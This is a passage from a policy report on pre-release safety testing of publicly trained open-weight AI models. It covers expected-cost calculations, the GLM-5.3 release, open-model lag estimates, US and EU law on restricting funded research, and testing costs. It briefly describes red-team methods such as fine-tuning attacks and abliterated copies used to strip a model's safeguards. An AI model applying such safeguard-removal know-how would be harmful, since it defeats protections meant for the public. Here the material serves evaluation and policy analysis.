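| d | Delay in months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Benefit lost per month of delay | $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
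| C | Cost of the test | $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| f | Chance that a safe model fails the test | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| L | Loss from withholding a safe model | $50 million | $50 million | $1 million |
| | **Expected harm prevented** | **$6 million** | **$1.2 million** | **$6,000** |
| | **Expected cost** | **$2.5 million** | **$2.5 million** | **$170,000** |

In the first case, the team should test before publishing. There is a 99% chance that the model is safe and worth $50 million to the public, and a 1% chance that publishing it adds $1 billion of harm. Publishing at once is therefore worth $39.5 million on average, but testing first is worth $43 million. A team that published because the average was positive, without calculating the value of testing first, would make the mistake Henry described.

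The hosted model fails the rule only because the company could withdraw it. Setting k at 0.8 assumes that the company notices the misuse and acts before most of the harm is done. That is reasonable for a fraud campaign that runs for months, but much less so for instructions for making a weapon, which a user needs to obtain only once. If k were 0.5, testing the hosted model would prevent an expected $3 million of harm and would be worth the delay too.

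The rule also supports testing open-weight models at a lower level of risk than hosted ones. With these figures, testing is worth the delay if the chance of danger is above about 0.4% for the open model, compared with about 2% for the hosted model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the Chinese company Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, similarly recommends that developers set more conservative triggers for testing when they plan to publish the weights, because they will have no controls to fall back on. But it applies only to models near the frontier in some dangerous ability, so that other open models do not face the same burden.

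Delaying release to test the small university model is far from worthwhile, and a cheaper test would not change that. Even a free, instant test would have an expected cost of $20,000, because it would wrongly stop one safe model in fifty. A programme could still screen small models automatically if a bad result led to a closer look instead of a ban.

The first case is less secure than it looks. If r rises above about 0.79, the expected harm prevented falls below $2.5 million and the test is no longer worth running. That limit would rise to about 0.88 if the team tested while finishing other work required before release, so that the test added no delay.

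### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai faced this decision in August 2026. It presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that Z.ai wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. Z.ai missed its announced release date and published the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai had added two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability.

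Two weeks is shorter than the month in the invented cases, and Z.ai still released a model that was very useful to attackers. In October the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Z.ai may have missed this ability in its evaluation, or found it and decided that the risk was acceptable.

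Even if the test found nothing, two more weeks could have given defenders time to repair software, a benefit that the rule leaves out. A programme could count this benefit, but only if it warned defenders about the coming model.

### How far are open models behind closed ones?

The main objection to testing most publicly trained models is that a release adds little because similar tools already exist, which is an argument about r. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) sets out how to assess marginal risk and warns that the answer depends on what the release is compared with. A comparison with a hosted model should consider how well that model's safeguards work, since criminals can sometimes get round those too. The assessment should also allow for defences improving in response to the new risk.

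Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, did as well on the short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier, and as well on the networks as one released almost seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an index that combines several hacking tests, though they warn that some models' scores come from only a few of those tests.

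Other estimates cover more general abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses how long a person takes to do the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) takes the best open model's score on a general index and finds when a public closed model first reached it.

| Source and date | Ability | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
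| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data and raise its score. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

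### From months to marginal risk

A lag in months can give a rough value for r. Suppose a dangerous model would cause harm at a steady rate for a year, after which defenders would have adapted. If another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later, the first release is responsible for only four of the twelve months of harm, so r is about 0.67 and the test in the first invented case is still worth the delay. If the other developer were only one month behind, r would be about 0.92 and the test would not be worth the delay.

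A team whose open model matched the best closed ones might lead other open models by four months or more, but a team that only matched the best open models would have a much shorter lead, or none. For example, GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a general index at release, according to IT之家. Moonshot had planned to publish Kimi K3's weights only a month before GLM-5.3 came out.

Despite the tie in general ability, GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, UK AISI and CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. Z.ai reported almost the same score for GLM-5.2, so its figure of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 is probably comparable. Someone who had judged GLM-5.3 by its general ability would have concluded that it added almost nothing to Kimi K3. Testers therefore have to estimate r separately for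 each dangerous ability.

A model that can do nothing new may still add risk if it lets a criminal make many more attempts for the same money. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

### How do publicly trained models compare?

Companies, most of them Chinese, make the leading open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, about three months behind the best Chinese one. A criminal in Europe can download any of these models, so requiring safety tests before the release of models trained on European public computers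 protects Europeans only from the risk those models would add.

For Apertus, that is probably very little. Judging by Orange Cyberdefense's tests, r must be close to 1 for hacking, so a month's delay to test that ability again would be hard to justify.

But a programme should not assume that every model trained on its machines will be as weak. Epoch AI puts the training compute of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is slightly less than the first Apertus 70B used, yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5. Public machines can therefore supply enough compute for a strong model if the team has good data and training methods. EUROPA's developers hope to build one in 2027. If their model matched the best open models of its time, r would still be high for most abilities, but the developers would have to test the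 model to know which ones.

For specialised scientific models, r depends on which similar models people can already download. The best Chinese chatbot, for example, is not a substitute for a protein model that predicts how a virus will behave. If no similar biology models are available, r could be low even for models as small as the protein models trained on Isambard-AI.

### The argument from accumulation

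The usual reply to the marginal-risk objection is that small increases in risk add up. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that developers could inadvertently release an unacceptably dangerous technology this way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it bad risk management to judge an open release only against the developer's previous one.

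Comparing a model with its rivals can also mislead developers who publish at the same time. Suppose four developers are about to release similar models, each with the figures from the first invented case, and any one model would be enough to cause all the harm. Each developer can truthfully say that the harm would happen without its model, so r is 1 for each of them and none of them tests. If all four tested, and the tests caught either all the models or none, they would together spend about $10 million and prevent $12 million of expected harm.

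This is a good argument for a rule that covers every developer, but a weaker one for a gate in a single public programme, because one programme cannot make the other three developers wait. If EuroHPC held back a model while Moonshot published a better one, Europe would lose the model and gain almost no safety. The programme's example might persuade others to test, but it would need some evidence that this was likely before counting it as a benefit.

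Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with an internet search and no AI, would show the total risk however many models came out. But a fixed baseline is a poor guide to an individual release, because a model could look too risky against it even when a stronger one was already on thousands of computers. A funder would do better to use current models as the baseline when deciding about a release, and the fixed baseline when deciding how much to spend on defence. The 2025 safety report notes that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

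### What if the harm is already visible?

H and r are hard to estimate even after a release, as the disagreement over GLM-5.3 shows. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April. People had described Mythos, a closed model, as dangerously good at hacking. Lambert had argued that GLM-5.3 was just as capable and that there was little public evidence of serious damage more than a month after its release.

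By the end of October he was less confident, because reports of critical software flaws and successful attacks had risen sharply. He largely stood by his argument but no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal using the Firefox attacks, for example, would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

GLM-5.3 may not have been as capable as Lambert assumed, since it scored 160 on the hacking index that Mantell and Stewart describe, while the preview version of Mythos scored 165. A month is also a short time to look for damage, because victims can take much longer to notice an attack. If damage appears, it is hard to tell how much came from GLM-5.3 and how much from closed models or people working without AI. Lambert's evidence is a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it does not justify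 setting H close to zero.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the team would otherwise publish without a test. With the other figures from the first case, however, publishing an untested model does more harm than good on average once p, the probability that the model is dangerous, rises above about 5%. The team should then withhold the model by default, and a test is useful because it may justify a release. Above about 11%, even passing the test would not justify a release, because the test misses four dangerous models in ten.

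A bigger problem arises when the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows how likely it is. Suppose the small university model could, in the worst case, contribute to a pandemic costing $1 trillion. The expected harm prevented is $3 million if p is 0.01%, which makes the test worth $170,000, but only $30,000 if p is 0.0001%, which does not. Nobody has the evidence to tell a chance of one in ten thousand from one in a million for a disaster that has never happened, so the result would depend on a guess. The rule could even justify testing a model that identifies crop pests if someone assumed a large enough disaster.

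The test is also likely to be worst at finding these dangers, because testers look for harms they have thought of, and an unprecedented disaster may come from a harm nobody thought of. A value of 0.6 for s might be reasonable for known hacking techniques but far too high for a new way of making a weapon.

For harms on this scale, a programme could set a limit on what a model may be able to do instead of estimating the expected cost. It might refuse to publish any model that gave a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Somebody would still have to choose the limit and decide which models could plausibly reach it, but they could use evidence from biology and from tests of similar models. Estimating expected cost is better suited to fraud and ordinary hacking, where police and insurers have records of what past attacks cost.

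## May a government hold back research it has paid for?

A US agency can probably require researchers to test a model before they publish it. It would have much more trouble defending a general power to refuse publication. In 1991, a federal court rejected a clause granting that power. A university that accepted such a clause today could also lose an export-control exemption that helps its foreign students and staff take part in research. The law is less settled for model weights than for papers, because the courts have not decided whether weights count as speech.

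### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting technology from US universities. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a lot of technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication contributed little. President Reagan then signed National Security Decision Directive 189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification where national security requires control.

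Classification would be a clumsy way to run a testing gate. Under the directive, agencies are supposed to decide whether work should be secret before they award a grant, when there is no model to test. If an agency classified a model halfway through training, team members without security clearance would have to stop work, and the team would need a different computer. A testing gate would instead stop developers from publishing an unclassified model until it had been tested, and the directive does not provide for that.

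The directive allows restrictions that a statute authorises, and *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that its wording and the memo circulated with it left the administration a loophole. A president can also replace the directive without asking Congress, but later administrations have kept it. Rice (2001), in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189*, confirmed as national security adviser that it remained in effect. The Defense Department told its own agencies much the same in a memo that the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

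Contract officers have not always followed the policy. Brickley's *Contract conflicts* reports that Duke University used to see about one government contract a year that required scientists to submit unclassified fundamental research for review before publication, but saw four in the months after the attacks of September 2001. The policy may come under pressure again because a White House strategy released in August 2026 calls for "novel security solutions" for American research (Nextgov, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, 2026).

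### How an approval clause can bring in export controls

The Commerce Department's export rules restrict both what people send abroad and what they show to foreigners inside the United States. If a professor gives controlled technology to a Chinese student in a Texas laboratory, the law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". Most campus research is exempt from these rules under the fundamental research exclusion, which lets foreign members of a university take part without a licence, as UT Austin's *Export Control University Exceptions* explains.

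The current text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, works like this:

1. Technology or software that results from fundamental research is outside the export rules if the researchers intend to publish it.
2. They count as intending to publish only if they are free to do so without restriction.
3. A sponsor may still review the work to protect a patent, if this causes only a temporary delay, or to keep its own confidential information out of the publication.
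4. If the government can review the work and refuse permission to publish, the exclusion does not apply until the researchers have satisfied that control and are free to publish.
5. Without the exclusion, the university has to find out whether it needs a licence to share the technology with each foreign colleague.

Universities apply the rule strictly. Under University of California guidance, research no longer counts as fundamental if the sponsor will consider withholding the results during its review. Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* also rules out projects that restrict team members by citizenship.

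Whether a university that loses the exclusion needs a licence depends on how the export rules classify the technology and which country the colleague comes from. For a short time, model weights had their own classification. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 for closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and exempted open-weight models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The bureau's reason for the exemption, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks".

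The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the classification for weights. The text on fundamental research does not mention weights. A typical university language model would therefore probably need no licence, even if an approval clause had disqualified it from the exclusion. But the university would have to check, and a model specialised in something the rules control, such as certain pathogens, could need one.

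The department can also send a single organisation a letter saying it now needs a licence. It did this to Anthropic in June 2026, which led to the suspension of Fable 5. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a user who only sends questions to a hosted model probably does not receive an export, but someone who gets the weights probably does.

This distinction would matter to a team whose model failed a test. Once the team decides to keep the weights private permanently, the exclusion no longer covers them, and giving the files to a foreign student could count as an export. Letting the student use the model through a server probably would not. A team that publishes its weights faces less risk, because material posted on a public website is generally outside the rules, according to Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information*.

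Scientists who work for a federal agency or a federally funded research centre, which includes most of the energy department's laboratories, can go through their employer's own publication review and keep the exclusion. The energy department could therefore require its laboratory staff to get approval before publishing, and they would keep the exclusion, while a university team using the same supercomputer might lose it under the same requirement.

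### Stanford and the artificial heart

The 1991 case was about research on an artificial heart. In August 1989, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced two five-year contracts for the research, worth about $1.5 million each. Philip Oyer, a Stanford surgeon who had worked on such devices for almost twenty years, submitted a proposal.

The contract's confidentiality clause required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings, and the government's contracting officer could object. If the researchers disputed the objection, the officer had another 60 days to decide. After that, they could only go to court. Stanford opposed the clause from the start and signed the contract in 1990 on condition that the two sides settle the matter. When they failed to, the government withdrew the contract and a week later awarded it to St. Louis University, which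 apparently had no objection to the clause.

Stanford sued, and Judge Harold Greene of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in its favour in *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), usually called *Stanford v. Sullivan*. The clause was a prior restraint because it let the government stop speech before publication instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints, even temporary ones, violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and Greene held that this protection covers science as well as politics and art. The government conceded that it could not have imposed the clause on scientists it was not paying, so Greene had to decide whether paying them made the clause lawful.

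Four months earlier, in *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court had allowed the government to forbid staff at publicly funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. Greene had to follow that decision, but found two reasons why it did not settle Stanford's case. First, clinic staff could still talk about abortion outside the funded project, while Oyer's team could not discuss their project's results without permission, even on their own time. Second, the Supreme Court had described universities as a "traditional sphere of free expression" and said that vague or overly broad funding conditions could not restrict speech there.

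Greene found the clause plainly too vague. It let the contracting officer block findings that might lead to "erroneous conclusions" and threaten public health, or that might have adverse effects on the agency. Greene asked how certain the threat would have to be and who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, since the officer was apparently neither a doctor nor a scientist. A researcher could be sure of obeying the clause only by getting the officer's approval before publishing anything. Greene ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

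A testing gate with a vague standard, such as "unacceptable risk to the public", would have the same fault. A published threshold on a named test would be easier to defend. Greene's other objection has less force against a gate that covers only weights. The government had argued that its clause applied to the project and not to the researchers as people, but Greene thought nobody could separate what Oyer had learned on the project from what he already knew without intrusively examining his thinking. A computing centre can use its logs to identify the weights that came from its machines, and the team could still lecture and write about the model while the files stayed private.

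### Does the ruling still hold?

A single trial judge decided *Stanford v. Sullivan*, and other courts do not have to follow that decision. Schaffer (2025) points out in *Speech-Related Conditions on Federal Funding in the University Context* that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can restrict speech through conditions on university research.

In 1998 the Supreme Court was more tolerant of vague criteria, letting a federal arts agency consider general standards of decency when choosing whom to fund. Public computing time is usually awarded competitively too, so an agency would have a lot of freedom in selecting projects, but that freedom may not extend to controlling what the winners publish. In 2013 the Court rejected a rule that required organisations fighting AIDS abroad to adopt a policy against prostitution to get American money. It said the government may set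 conditions that define what a programme pays for but not ones that control speech outside it, and admitted that the line is often unclear. A condition on weights trained with public computing time looks more like the permitted kind.

The case law may soon change, because the Trump administration has used research funding to pressure universities. Edwards (2025), in *Federal Funding Restrictions, Academic Research, and the First Amendment*, describes how the administration cancelled grants and told agencies not to fund work connected with diversity, environmental justice or what it calls gender ideology. Edwards, a law professor, thinks most of these restrictions are unconstitutional, but expects universities to have difficulty challenging the criteria for new competitive grants.

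Universities won most of the early cases. In September 2025 a federal judge found that the government had violated Harvard's free speech rights by cutting off more than $2 billion of research funding, and the administration appealed. But in August the Supreme Court had let NIH keep hundreds of other grants cancelled while a lawsuit continued, reasoning that claims about terminated grants probably belong in a separate court that hears federal contract disputes. A university that refused a publication clause might therefore have to challenge the clause in one court and seek its lost money in another. Schaffer also doubts that today's Supreme Court would protect universities as *Rust* suggests. The Court has not discussed the constitutional status of academic freedom for nearly 20 years, and only three of its current members were on it then.

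The disputes continued in 2026. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) describes a proposed federal rule that would have political appointees review grants before agencies award them. The Republican senator Susan Collins criticised this review and the rule's terms for ending grants, while Democrats on the appropriations committees wanted the government to drop the whole rule. A university that has just fought over its grants has good reason to distrust a clause that lets the same agencies decide which models it can publish. That distrust would prove justified if a tester began to check a model's politics as well as its ability to help with weapons. A test of politics would discriminate by viewpoint, which courts treat much more harshly than a limit on dangerous abilities.

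### Are weights speech or a tool?

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression. It also ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants had no proper access to a court. The judges said they were not ruling on all software. The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

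Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The government let him export a printed chapter containing such code without a licence, but not the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but held that courts should also consider what the code can do. The government can therefore regulate code for its effects if it has an important reason and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. A year later a third court used similar reasoning to uphold a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

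Weights are harder to fit into this framework because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas programmers use source code to communicate with each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* goes further, arguing that a law can restrict the transfer of dangerous weights because the law targets what the weights do, and weights generally express nothing. The law professor Salib argues that the output of AI models is not protected speech in itself, and would give it the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking or listening, such as loudspeakers.

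Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that a language model should count as speech because it is made out of human expression and models expressive activity. That seems a stretch for every weights file, since it would protect a model trained to find software flaws as strongly as a pamphlet. A university team has a better argument, because it publishes weights partly to communicate with other scientists, who can examine them to learn how the model works and run the model to check the paper's results. Interpretability researchers do read weights, though with the help of other programs.

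The comparison with software also affects how export controls apply, because the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people can hardly read. If weights resemble source code, they have a stronger claim to free-speech protection, but sharing them with a foreign student is more likely to count as an export. If they resemble object code, both the free-speech claim and the export problem may be weaker. Calling them "technology", as Rozenshtein does in the export debate, avoids the comparison with object code.

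Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that a licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That means a clear standard, a quick decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. An agency would lose little by accepting these, since a good review process needs most of them anyway.

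Even with these protections, the agency might have to prove that its gate prevents real harm. That would be harder for a model with little marginal risk, such as Apertus, than for a biology model with no public equivalent. A ruling that weights are merely a tool would help the government only with the weights, because the paper is speech and the training code probably is too. With a fully open model, the agency might therefore be able to hold back the weights but not the code for training a copy.

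### Testing and reporting without permission

A programme could require a team to test its model and report the results, but let the team decide whether to release it. This would be easier to defend than requiring official approval, because no official could suppress anything. Researchers already have to report results to their funders, and scores on a dangerous-capability test are not very different.

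| Condition on university researchers | Fundamental research exclusion | Free speech |
|---|---|---|
| Test, report, then publish at any time | Probably kept | Low risk if the report is factual |
| Wait 30 days for an outside test, then publish whatever the result | Uncertain during the wait | Some risk, because even a short restraint counts |
| Publish the weights only if an agency approves | Lost until the agency approves | Serious risk if weights are speech, and less if they are a tool |
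| Publish the paper only if an agency approves | Lost until the agency approves | Very serious risk |

The wait's status under export law is also unclear. The exclusion for fundamental research allows a short delay to protect a patent but has no equivalent for safety. A court or the Commerce Department might treat a fixed wait as a restriction that ends after 30 days. The exclusion would then apply again once researchers were free to publish, so the practical effect would be small.

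A duty to report also carries some legal risk, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges objected that companies had to give opinions about controversial speech and then act as censors for the state. A requirement to report test scores and methods would be easier to defend in court than one that made a university declare its model "unsafe for society".

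Under this approach, a team could still report an alarming score one day and publish the weights the next. The funder could refuse the team computing time in future, but the weights would already have spread. The government might try an emergency export letter like the one it sent Anthropic, but the exemption for published software makes it doubtful that such a letter could stop a university from posting its weights. Most university teams would probably not release a model after finding that it helped people make weapons, because they would risk their reputation and their next grant. Only a power to block the release would be enough to stop the occasional team that did go ahead.

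### Ethics review and dangerous pathogens

Scientists already need permission for some publicly funded research. Researchers at American universities normally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants, before they experiment on people. The government made these boards a condition of research funding after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed black men with syphilis for decades and did not give them penicillin when it became available.

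In *The New Censorship*, the legal historian Hamburger (2004) argues that requiring researchers to get approval from institutional review boards is unconstitutional licensing. A professor needs permission for a dangerous medical experiment, but may also need it just to ask people about their political opinions. Hamburger compares the boards to the licensors who had to approve books before printing in seventeenth-century England. He considers the modern system harder to resist because it works through universities and appeals to good motives.

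Defenders reply that nobody has a right to federal money without promising to protect the people being studied. Hamburger answers that reviewing a proposal to decide whether to fund it is different from setting up a permanent licensing system inside universities, which often covered research the government was not funding. His warning is fair for compute programmes too. If EuroHPC or NAIRR required each university to create a model review committee, the committee could easily end up reviewing every model on campus.

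His argument is less convincing against ethics review as a whole. A review board controls what a researcher does to another person, and the state can regulate that even when the researcher plans to write about it. Interviews are closer to ordinary speech, and since 2019 the federal rules have excluded oral history and journalism. Review boards do most of their work before a study begins and do not normally decide whether its results can be published. They are therefore a good precedent for reviewing a training plan, including whether the team should filter dangerous biology out of its data, but a weak one for withholding a finished model.

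The rules on dangerous pathogens are closer to the problem of open weights, because in both cases research results could help someone hurt strangers. A US policy issued in 2024 covered research on listed pathogens and toxins, and experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Researchers first checked whether the policy covered their project, a committee at their institution reviewed that judgement, and the funding agency had to approve a plan for reducing the risk. Researchers had to seek another review if their results turned out more dangerous than expected.

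The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. A day earlier, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The office missed that deadline. Under the order, an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The suspension applied before researchers had a settled definition of what they could no longer do, which is a good reason for a compute programme to define its grounds for refusing a release before it starts refusing any.

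Several parts of the 2024 policy would work for models. Its scope was narrow enough that it did not affect most biologists, and review began before the experiment but could reopen when the facts changed. A compute programme could ask about dangerous abilities at the application stage and test only the models that seemed likely to have them. But scientists can publish a paper about a dangerous virus while keeping the virus in a secure laboratory, whereas publishing an open-weight model releases the very thing that could cause harm.

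When publication itself was the danger, the US government relied on persuasion. In late 2011, a federal advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on NIH-funded work that made bird flu spread between ferrets. The journals had no legal duty to comply. After seeing revised versions and hearing more about the benefits, the board changed its advice in March 2012, and the journals published both papers in full. The delay gave experts time to debate the risks, but it depended on the authors and editors cooperating.

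### Academic freedom in Europe

One of those bird flu papers came from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam. The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send the manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research, but a Dutch court ruled in 2013 that this work was not basic enough and upheld the licence requirement. An appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds.

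European law generally leaves governments more room for such restrictions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and academic freedom, but allows limits that have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with particular care but does not presume them unlawful. A short test for a few powerful models would probably meet these standards, but a month's wait for every small university model might not. EuroHPC would also be adding the condition to a system that already allows some results to stay closed, through Horizon Europe's exceptions.

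## Who would bear the costs of a testing gate?

The computing time for a basic safety test would cost a university team a few thousand dollars, which is little compared with the cost of training the model. Specialists cost far more. An outside audit can cost more than all the computing time in a large academic award, and a laboratory trial with human volunteers can cost millions. Testing would also delay people who are waiting for the weights.

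A trigger set at 10^24 FLOP or above would exempt most academic models from these costs. The main exceptions are national language models and, if the trigger depends on the subject, small biology models. Testing a small biology model could cost many times as much as training it.

### What the tests cost

Question sets are the cheapest tests. HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks that Stanford researchers released in 2022, took 540 to 4,200 GPU hours per open model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Later researchers used only a sample of the questions and ranked the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Sampling is riskier for a safety test, because a dangerous ability might show up in only a few questions.

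Testing AI agents costs more because the model takes many steps on each task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, or roughly $4,400 per model. Running every test eight times would have cost about $320,000.

Safety testers need repeated runs because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a hacking task once in a hundred attempts, a tester who tries eight times has a 92% chance of seeing only failures. The tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. At the prices UK AISI estimated for long attacks on a simulated network, 300 attempts would cost about $360 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $13,800 with GLM-5.2.

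Publicly trained models are usually among the cheaper ones to test. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that a set of difficult tasks for AI assistants cost $1,265 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $15 on the open-weight Llama 3.2 90B, at April 2025 prices.

Outside specialists charge much more than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the least thorough kind of outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, the next level $1 million or more, and the levels above that several million a year. These audits cover a leading company's safety and security practices as well as its models, so examining a single university model should be cheaper.

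The most expensive tests involve people. METR (2026) published one researcher's account of a trial run with the research group Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The AI models seemed to help with individual steps, but made no significant difference to how many novices completed all three core tasks. Most experts had expected a larger effect, partly because models were already beating virologists on written questions. A team that relied on written questions to save money could therefore withhold a fairly safe model.

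Most of the cost of such a trial is fixed, since adding another model is straightforward once the volunteers are there. The researcher proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests can be trusted, but warns that this works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result. Developers cannot do that once the weights are published. A team planning an open release would have to pay for its own trial, wait for the next one or rely on results from similar models.

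Published prices for secure storage and legal work are hard to find. Storage is cheap, since a model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes. The main expense is controlling who can copy the files. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, access logs and nondisclosure agreements, all of which take staff time. Developers and testers usually negotiate a new contract for each assessment, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so a standard contract would save legal fees.

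Finally, a testing gate would delay release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or about a month, is appropriate for most tests of systemic risk. Testers often get much less. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to collect published access times and spot-checked the results. UK AISI had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of the same model because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long, so a very short test can waste the money spent on it.

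### An example from a university

Suppose a university team gets 100,000 H100 hours, as much as one partner contributed to the NAIRR pilot for training a scientific model. The team trains a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 58,000 hours and leaves 42,000 for failed runs, fine-tuning and experiments. A doctoral student on a four-year contract leads the work and finishes the model a year before the funding ends.

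The cost of a one-month test depends on three assumptions:

- The testers run question sets on the original model, an abliterated copy and a fine-tuned copy, at 500 hours each. IBM's 13-billion-parameter Granite model needed up to 1,000 hours for HELM, so a model about half the size might need half as much.
- They try 50 fine-tuning attacks, each on 305 million tokens, the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. One attack takes about nine hours, so all 50 take 450.
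- They spend another 500 hours on agent tasks.

In the six-month version, the testers repeat all this three times as the team revises the model. They also attempt one much larger attack using an eighth of the original training compute, roughly the amount available to OpenAI's hypothetical attacker. The student spends a quarter of each month preparing files and answering questions.

| | One-month test | Six-month test |
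|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 2,450 H100 hours | 14,650 H100 hours |
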